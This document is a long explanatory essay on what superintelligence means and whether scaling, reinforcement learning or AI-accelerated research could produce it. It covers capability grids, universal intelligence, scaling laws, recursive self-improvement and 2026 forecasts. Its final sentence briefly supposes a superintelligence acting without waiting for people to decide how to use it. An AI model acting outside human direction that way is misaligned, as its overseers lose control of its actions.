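| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None (this would be a superintelligence) |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on a few. If a model proves open conjectures, this doesn't raise its rating in areas where it is still mediocre. To count as general, a system must also be able to learn new tasks and ask a person for help when it needs it.

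KataGo belongs in the bottom row of the narrow column despite the ring attack, because the grid has no separate category for rare but serious errors.

Another criticism is that the grid treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead proposed five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

Current models are also hard to place on the grid. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that placing them would require a standard set of tasks, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human cognition or reliably compare models with people. But METR found that recent models judge philosophical arguments worse than people do, which is enough to rule out the bottom right-hand cell for now.

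### A score over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. An environment μ is anything the agent can act in, such as a maze or a game. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent then takes an action.

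V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so none can dominate the score just by offering larger rewards. The sum covers every such environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance.

K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight to reward agents for using Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

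A made-up example with only three environments shows the effect:

| | 3 bits (weight 1/8) | 5 bits (weight 1/32) | 10 bits (weight 1/1,024) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's reward | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| Generalist's reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.094 |

The specialist is perfect at the most complex task but scores less than a fifth as high as the generalist. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score below a very crude agent. That agent keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. It learns a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would need reprogramming.

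The measure rewards success in unfamiliar environments because nobody tells the agent which environment it is in. Preparing for a few environments adds little to the total score, so to score high, an agent must work out new environments while acting in them.

However, the unfamiliar environments that most affect an agent's score are simple. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. A 12-letter word takes up about 100 bits in a text file, and describing a hospital would presumably take far more. Legg and Hutter admit that they don't know how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. A system could therefore beat people on this measure without being better at their jobs.

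#### What a perfect score allows

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

Even AIXI can fail badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the 13th note, any sensible player will say yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI would presumably say yes. As Genewein and colleagues explain, no agent gets a higher weighted average reward across environments than AIXI, but AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

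#### Why nobody can calculate it

To find an environment's complexity, one would have to rule out every shorter program. But some programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, which is known as the halting problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this as the reason the score can't be computed. Someone who finds a 50-bit program for an environment knows that its complexity is at most 50, but a 40-bit program that is still running might also describe it.

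Legg and Hutter call their formula a definition rather than a test. They suggest estimating an agent's score by testing it in randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops an approximation because the original formula can't evaluate real agents directly.

The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Switching languages changes an environment's complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but 20 bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of a million. Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language was simple. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that an unlucky choice of language can make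 AIXI behave very badly. So even the theoretical ideal relies on an assumption about which environments are likely.

### Comparison with today's systems

| | Today's systems | Would a superintelligence have to do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Superhuman at some tasks, poor at others | Yes, by every definition above |
| Forming new concepts | Good evidence of new combinations, little of new concepts | Yes, if this counts as a domain of interest |
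| Learning from experience | Weights usually stay fixed during use | Yes, but not necessarily by changing its weights |
| Knowing when it is out of its depth | Often confident when wrong | Yes, by Morris and colleagues' definition |
| Examples needed | Usually far more than a person needs | Only where examples are scarce; otherwise conjecture |
| Worst-case reliability | Gross errors in rare situations | Mostly conjecture |

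The ability to form new concepts is perhaps the most disputed difference. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. If this is right, such systems would exceed people only in speed and memory. They imagine a current model trained on just as much text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. They think it highly unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity.

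This comparison is a little unfair, because no person before Newton's time arrived at general relativity either. Developing the theory took many people more than two centuries of experiments and mathematics. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested the fairer test of giving an AI system only what Einstein knew and seeing whether it finds the theory. He thought no system at the time could.

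A superintelligence would have to learn from experience in some form, because nobody can outperform a ten-year research programme without building on the results of the first year. Keeping good notes might be enough for this. GPT-6 Astra did much better at unfamiliar games when its software kept a fuller record of earlier moves, although its weights never changed. Digital systems also have an advantage over people, because developers can pass on what one copy has learned to all the others.

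It is less clear how many examples a superintelligence would need to learn from. A system that practised a million times as much as any person would still meet Good's definition if it performed well enough. But some domains offer very few examples, such as the first weeks of a new disease, where a system that needed millions of cases would do worse than doctors. This is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to learn from few examples in such domains, but not in all domains.

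A system can get superhuman results and still be unreliable in the worst case, as KataGo shows. A superintelligence would presumably avoid mistakes that an ordinary person could easily spot, because otherwise people would be better than it at checking its work. It might still have weaknesses that only a very determined opponent could find. People have such weaknesses too, so a system could have them and still surpass people.

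### Whether a mind could exceed the human range

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, thinks that artificial minds will differ from human ones only in speed and memory. His argument starts from the universality of computation. In an article on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he explains that a general-purpose computer with the right program can imitate anything that physical objects do, given enough time and memory. The rest of the argument runs roughly as follows:

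1. The human brain is a general-purpose computer, so only speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
2. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
3. If people still couldn't understand something after that, it would have to be something that has no explanation.

Deutsch sets out the first two steps in *David Deutsch*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The third comes from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, as quoted in an online discussion called *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*. In that passage, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch considers Rees's suggestion equivalent to believing in the supernatural.

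Both sides agree that people can understand things chimpanzees can't. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's dominant position to the "unique ingenuity of our brains". If one change in brains made such a difference, another might too. Deutsch thinks there was only one such jump, from minds that can't create explanations to minds that can create any. On his view, people have made this jump and chimpanzees haven't, so comparing the two doesn't show that a further jump is possible. He even thinks that someone could in principle program an ape's brain with a human intellect.

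The weakest part of Deutsch's argument seems to be the step from computing to understanding. One participant in the online discussion says that, with an endless notebook and enough time, he could carry out an enormous calculation without knowing what the result meant. A defender replies that Deutsch doesn't equate the two, which is why he has a separate notion of a "universal explainer". But then the universality of computation doesn't show that people can explain everything. The remaining evidence is that people haven't found an explanation they can't grasp, but they might not recognise one if they did.

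Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objects that many adults struggle with everyday reading tasks, and doubts that they could have developed the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch attributes their difficulty to culture and motivation, except in cases of brain damage. He compares them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel replies that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch thinks some unknown feature of the twins' upbringing could explain the similarity. Neither argument settles much, because test scores measure what people can do now, and Deutsch's claim is about what they could do in principle.

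Another participant takes a middle position, accepting most of Deutsch's claim but only for people who have changed a great deal. He thinks that if someone gradually added better hardware to his brain, he might eventually understand anything. But he couldn't explain it to his present self, just as he couldn't have explained advanced semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten.

Bostrom and Deutsch also disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom's quality superintelligence does things people can't do in practice, while Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand in principle, with no time limit. Both could be right about an idea that would take an unaided person 10,000 years to grasp. Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale with the original Riemann proof, which nobody could read in full, although people could check any line of it.

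### Limits on any intelligence

Some problems would remain hard for any system. Suppose a computer looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities by checking every route, at a billion billion per second. It needs less than a tenth of a second for 20 cities but about 140,000 years for 30. A computer a million times faster would finish 30 cities in 51 days but would need almost five million years for 35.

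Real programs use much better methods than this and can often find a nearly shortest route quickly. Nobody knows whether every exact method must become impractically slow as the number of cities grows. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations, produced by AI, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how quickly the time needed to solve some hard problems grows with their size. If one of these refutations holds up, some problems will be easier than most researchers thought, though not necessarily easy. Genewein and colleagues also point out that a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, but that very strong chess takes far less computing power. We can therefore learn little about how useful a system could be from limits on exact solutions.

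A second limit comes from chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small errors grow quickly. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. A superintelligence might design better instruments, but it couldn't make up for missing measurements by reasoning more.

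Experiments also take time. If a project consists of nine months of thinking and three months of experiments, instant thinking makes it only four times as fast. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments because it chooses them better, and it could replace some with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations of systems such as whole organisms or societies could be precise enough. If a drug's side effects take five years to appear, a system that thinks a million times faster than a person may still have to wait five years.

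These limits don't determine whether a superintelligence could do something specific, such as cure ageing. Genewein and colleagues say nobody can answer such questions today.

#### Reliance on an inductive bias

Every learner also needs an inductive bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, and AIXI's is its preference for simple environments. Genewein and colleagues argue that, in practice, a system with too weak a bias has too many possibilities to search through. One with too strong a bias learns quickly but rules out some correct answers, however much computing power it has. A superintelligence would presumably have a better bias than today's systems, or be better at revising it, but the bias could still be wrong for a particular situation.

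A superintelligence that learned from data would still have a training distribution, however broad. New diseases, new laws and opponents looking for its weaknesses would take it outside that distribution. It would differ from current systems in how it coped. For example, a superintelligent spam filter still couldn't tell from the messages alone that a new user likes supermarket offers. But it could recognise that it didn't know, ask the user about one or two offers, and work out the rest from the answers. If the user's tastes later changed without any visible sign, it would still get some messages wrong until it had new evidence.

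## Whether scaling would produce a superintelligence

Researchers disagree about whether companies can build a superintelligence mainly by scaling, which means making models larger or using more data or computing power to train or run them. A formula predicts part of the result of one kind of scaling.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted

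loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, here averaged over a test text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

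1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many weights and ten times as much text, it gives

1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The larger run needs about 100 times as much computing power, because every weight takes part in processing every token. This halves the distance to the floor of 1.69, and halving it again would take about another hundredfold increase. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises from about 14% to 16%, and it could never exceed about 18%. The floor exists because nobody can fully predict text. For example, a story might continue with either "Tuesday" or "Wednesday", and more training won't let the model predict which.

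In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from one of the original paper's figures and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their constants give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, 1.89 for the larger run and a floor of 1.82. Both versions of the curve flatten in much the same way, but the floor is not known to two decimal places.

The law describes error on the training distribution, since the test text comes from the same kinds of sources as the training text. That error is also an average over all the test text. Suppose proofs make up a millionth of the test text and a model's loss on them falls from 2 to 1. Its overall loss falls by only 0.000001, which no one would notice on a graph, even though the model has become much better at proofs. A scaling law therefore can't predict when a model will be able to do a particular task, especially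 a rare or new one.

### OpenAI's figures for its base models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the losses of the company's base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet had any reinforcement learning. The losses were measured on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The probabilities below assume that the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual.

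| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought |
| Unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

These losses are not comparable with Chinchilla's, because code is more predictable than most writing and the models split text into different tokens.

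OpenAI's disclosure shows that pretraining was still improving in 2026, which outsiders had reason to doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the graph as showing little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a large drop starting with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Some of it therefore came from better methods, which change the constants in a scaling law, and not only from larger models and more training data.

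Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects the graph's shape is partly a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss without any change in ability. Even if the numbers are right, the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics, because nearly everything about the models was improving too. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

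The floor for this text is also unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.6, but 15% if it were 0.3.

### Four kinds of scaling

Until about 2024, "scaling" mostly meant pretraining larger models on more text. Companies now also use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and more agents working at once. The returns from each differ, and there is little public evidence on most of them.

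Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. So more than half of the recent progress seems to have come from reasoning, which combines reinforcement learning with more computation at answer time. But the dates don't fit perfectly, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration in April 2024, about five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

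For reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel remarked to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that there was no publicly known scaling law. That was nearly right. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues had published one for particular training recipes in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), based on more than 400,000 hours of processor time. Their curve is

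score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^b)

where C is the computing power used, M is the amount that brings half of the possible gain and b sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose the score starts at 20%, the ceiling is 80%, M is 1,000 hours and b is 1. The model then reaches 50% after 1,000 hours, 74.5% after 10,000 and 79.4% after 100,000. Beyond that, more training on the same tasks is nearly worthless, and the developer needs harder tasks or a better recipe.

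More computation at answer time can help a great deal without changing the model. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without improving its loss. Ord estimated from OpenAI's early charts in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that 100 times as much computation at answer time raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, and that reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much computation for the same gain. But a developer pays for training once and for longer answers every time someone asks a question. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists as one of the year's lessons that this kind of scaling was less important than people had believed.

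Running many agents works best when a task divides easily. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on a financial task that could be split up. On tasks where each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Newer models may coordinate better, but a chain of dependent steps will still be hard to divide.

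### Why scaling might be enough

One argument for scaling is that, although models do poorly outside their training distribution, developers can widen the distribution until it covers nearly everything of practical importance. This worked for CLIP, which handled sketches well after training on a web-sized collection that included sketches. A company that wants a model to do tax returns can likewise add tax returns to the training data, and the user doesn't mind whether the model has "really" generalised.

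The weakness of this argument is that a superintelligence would have to do work for which no examples exist yet. Patel seems to have this problem in mind. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, he doubts the prospect of superintelligence roughly because he thinks an AI system learns to do something only from examples of it.

A better argument is that scaling has repeatedly produced general methods as well as more knowledge. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought. Both methods help with unfamiliar input, and both came from training to predict text. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect in small experiments, where a model trained to combine two operations learned to combine more.

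Amodei holds a strong form of this view. He told Patel in February 2026 that he still believed his "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis from 2017, which holds that clever methods matter much less than a few basic ingredients. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (thezvi, 2026) lists these ingredients, which include computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that scales. When Patel objected that models depend on tasks with checkable answers, Amodei said that he already saw plenty of generalisation from those tasks to others. He conceded that this was where he could be wrong, in which case AI would master all tasks with checkable answers but might not get further.

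The 2026 record gives him some support, since the same kinds of models now prove theorems and learn new games. The rejected research papers and failed businesses are evidence against him, though some came from models that are no longer the newest.

### AI that speeds up AI research

If scaling current methods isn't enough, AI systems might find better ones. If each system helps build a more capable successor, people call the process recursive self-improvement.

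METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measure, studied how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own AI development between August and October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Taken at face value, that means scores would have grown only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

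Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. The case for acceleration also depends on the unreleased models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only the public ones, one could still argue for a single jump in spring followed by a return to the old rate.

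In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it could be true even though the company as a whole sped up by a factor of two. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, a project takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5). The remaining work includes waiting for experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks computing power could become a bigger constraint as others disappear.

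OpenAI's own figures look less dramatic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that, by OpenAI's version of Epoch's index, the company's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 for the whole field since late 2024. Meanwhile, agent work per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. More agent work evidently doesn't produce proportionally better models, at least not right away.

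People also still came up with most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, some of the researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

#### When self-improvement would take off

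Whether such a process speeds up or fizzles out depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next generation takes twice as much research as the last, it takes 2/1.5, or 1.33 times as long, and progress slows down despite the help. If it takes only 1.2 times as much research, each generation takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Starting with a generation that takes 12 months, the total time for any number of generations is then less than

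12 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 60 months

Real progress would hit physical limits long before reaching an infinite number of generations, but quite a few generations could fit into the last year. Nobody has measured either number well. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in this and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times.

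Pachocki expects the largest effect in pretraining. He points out that OpenAI's models suddenly began solving many open mathematical problems, and thinks an "avalanche" of pretraining advances could follow as soon as 2027. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. This difference seems important because Lean can check a proof with little compute, while a new pretraining method may look good in small runs and fail in a large one. His best argument is that researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

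### Why scaling might not be enough

Ordinary data contain very few examples of most things. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often some 4,000 concepts, such as particular animals, appear in the training data of models that handle pictures and text. Accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in its examples, so models need a disproportionate amount of data to learn rare concepts.

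Language models of the time showed a similar pattern with facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each question in a quiz. One large model correctly answered about 25% of the questions with around ten relevant documents and over 55% of those with around 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. At that rate, if a disease appears in ten documents, raising the model's accuracy on it by 30 points would take 10,000, and that many may not exist.

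This is a good argument against relying on web data alone, but it doesn't apply equally to every kind of scaling. A model can look up a rare fact instead of remembering it, and looking facts up helped in Kandpal and colleagues' tests. In areas with a verifier, a developer can generate as many examples as it can pay for.

#### How many examples people need

People need far less text than language models do. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a contest to train models on a similar amount. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is about a trillion words, or 10,000 times as many, and later models were trained on more.

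Children also see, hear and touch things, so comparing words alone may be unfair. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. But most of this visual data is highly repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. Another possible explanation is that evolution did much of the training. The human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, so it can't contain much detailed knowledge, but it could well contain a very good inductive bias.

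Amodei accepts that there is a puzzle here but doubts that it matters. He thinks a language model starts out as more of a blank slate than a person, so pretraining has to do part of what evolution did for us. Learning from examples in the prompt then falls between a person's short-term and long-term learning. On this view, it is better to compare a person learning a new job with a trained model reading about it. That comparison is fair for jobs like those in the model's training, but less useful for a new disease, unless training has taught the model to learn quickly from a handful of cases.

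### Learning after deployment

A deployed model usually starts every conversation with the same weights, so it doesn't improve with experience the way a new employee does over six months. The obvious remedy is to keep training it as it works, which researchers call continual learning. The main difficulty is that training a network on something new tends to damage what it learned earlier.

A model with two weights can show this. Suppose it multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It has learned weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so the input (1, 1) correctly gives 1. Now it trains on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 0. Only the first weight affects this answer, so training lowers it to 0. The model now gets the new fact right, but (1, 1) gives 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of 0 and 1 would satisfy both facts, and training on both together could find them. Training on the new fact alone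 does not, because the error it reduces doesn't depend on the old fact.

Developers can avoid the problem by mixing old examples with new ones, but doing this after every conversation would be expensive. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues gave a model a large store of memory slots and had it use only a few for each piece of text. To teach the model a new fact, they changed only the slots it used much more for that fact than for other text. The model's score on an older set of questions dropped by 89% after ordinary training on new facts, but by only 11% with their method, which taught the new facts about equally well.

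In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study notes. The model read a passage, wrote out what followed from it and trained on those notes. Reinforcement learning rewarded the notes that most improved its answers to questions about the passage. The model then answered 47% of the questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. However, it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones.

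These experiments used small models and simple facts, and remembering a fact is easier than learning a job. The usual alternative is to keep notes outside the weights, as GPT-6 Astra did in games, but a game is much shorter than six months of work. thezvi also questions how useful lasting learning would be when companies replace their models every couple of months. But a company could train each new model on the old one's experience, which is a slow form of continual learning.

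I suspect that matters less for the eventual outcome than for the timing.

### Positions and failed predictions

Amodei, Pachocki and Paul Christiano expect current methods to lead to systems far more capable than people, and all three want to slow down. Christiano helped invent the standard way of training models on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says AI research may soon speed up the way mathematics has, which could lead to billions of agents better than the best people at almost everything. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown in September. Amodei did the same that month, and thezvi mentions a follow-up essay on the laws Amodei wants.

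The best-known sceptics disagree with one another about what is missing:

- Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people and that the field was returning from an age of scaling to an age of research.
- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued on the same podcast two months earlier that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He wants systems that have goals and learn continually from the results of their own actions.
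- LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, mainly from video. He thinks that predicting text can't lead to human-level intelligence.
- François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, wants to combine neural networks with a search over short programs. In 2025 he said that his estimate of the time to AGI had dropped from ten years to five, because models had begun to adapt to new problems.
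- Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to work together with explicit symbols and rules.

Sutton's position is the most surprising, because supporters of scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). It argues that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thinks language models may be another method that will be beaten, since their knowledge comes from human writing. Reinforcement learning has since moved them somewhat closer to what he wants. Marcus could similarly say that models did best in 2026 when they worked with Lean or wrote Python programs, but he can't call the models themselves a failure, because they wrote the symbolic code.

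Both sides have made predictions that turned out wrong. In early 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He says this happened at Anthropic, but it did not happen across the industry as a whole. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person by about the end of 2025.

Sceptics have probably done worse at predicting specific abilities. LeCun said in January 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Sutskever said in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end because there is only one internet, yet OpenAI's losses fell steeply in 2026. His prediction is harder to score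 because it allows for new methods of pretraining.

Some people who took rapid progress seriously also underestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. Christiano says his most obvious mistake has been expecting things to move more slowly than they did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that Pachocki, by contrast, was disappointed with the pace earlier in 2026 but expected big leaps, which then came.

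### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasts of superintelligence are hard to compare because people define it differently and attach different conditions. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) gives Christiano's figure. Reed (2026) gives the forecast of Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026) summarises Greenblatt's forecast, and The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes Patel's.

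| Forecaster | Month in 2026 | What would exist | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | February | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% likely within ten years, probably much sooner | None stated |
| Irving | June | "Full-blown superintelligence" | Two to three years | None stated |
| Greenblatt | August | Superintelligence | Possibly 2032 or 2033 | AI research fully automated by 2030 or 2031 |
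| Patel | Late in the year | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Christiano | November | AI much better than people at almost everything | About a one-in-three chance within a year | Development doesn't slow down |

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast. thezvi says a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he lists several ways this could be wrong.

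The AI that Patel forecasts would fall just short of superintelligence by most definitions, because it would match the best experts rather than greatly exceed them. The forecast is still bold for someone who doubts that models can learn without examples. Greenblatt made his forecast before METR's report appeared, and he might now predict an earlier date. Christiano's forecast is based partly on that report, which relies on evidence the public can't see.

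Nearly all of these people work at AI companies, study the dangers of AI or interview those who do. They know more about current systems than most people, but someone who expected little from AI would be less likely to choose this work. A wider group gave much later dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, if science continued without major disruption. A survey one year earlier had given 2060. The 2023 answers are too old to count as a current forecast, and the 13-year shift between the surveys suggests that the researchers had no firm basis for either date.

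Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, gives no date. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, he argues that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He thinks that even then, no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Christiano could both be right about the next year if a company built a superintelligence but most workplaces hadn't yet worked out how to use it. However, the superintelligence Christiano describes might act without waiting for workplaces to decide how to use it.
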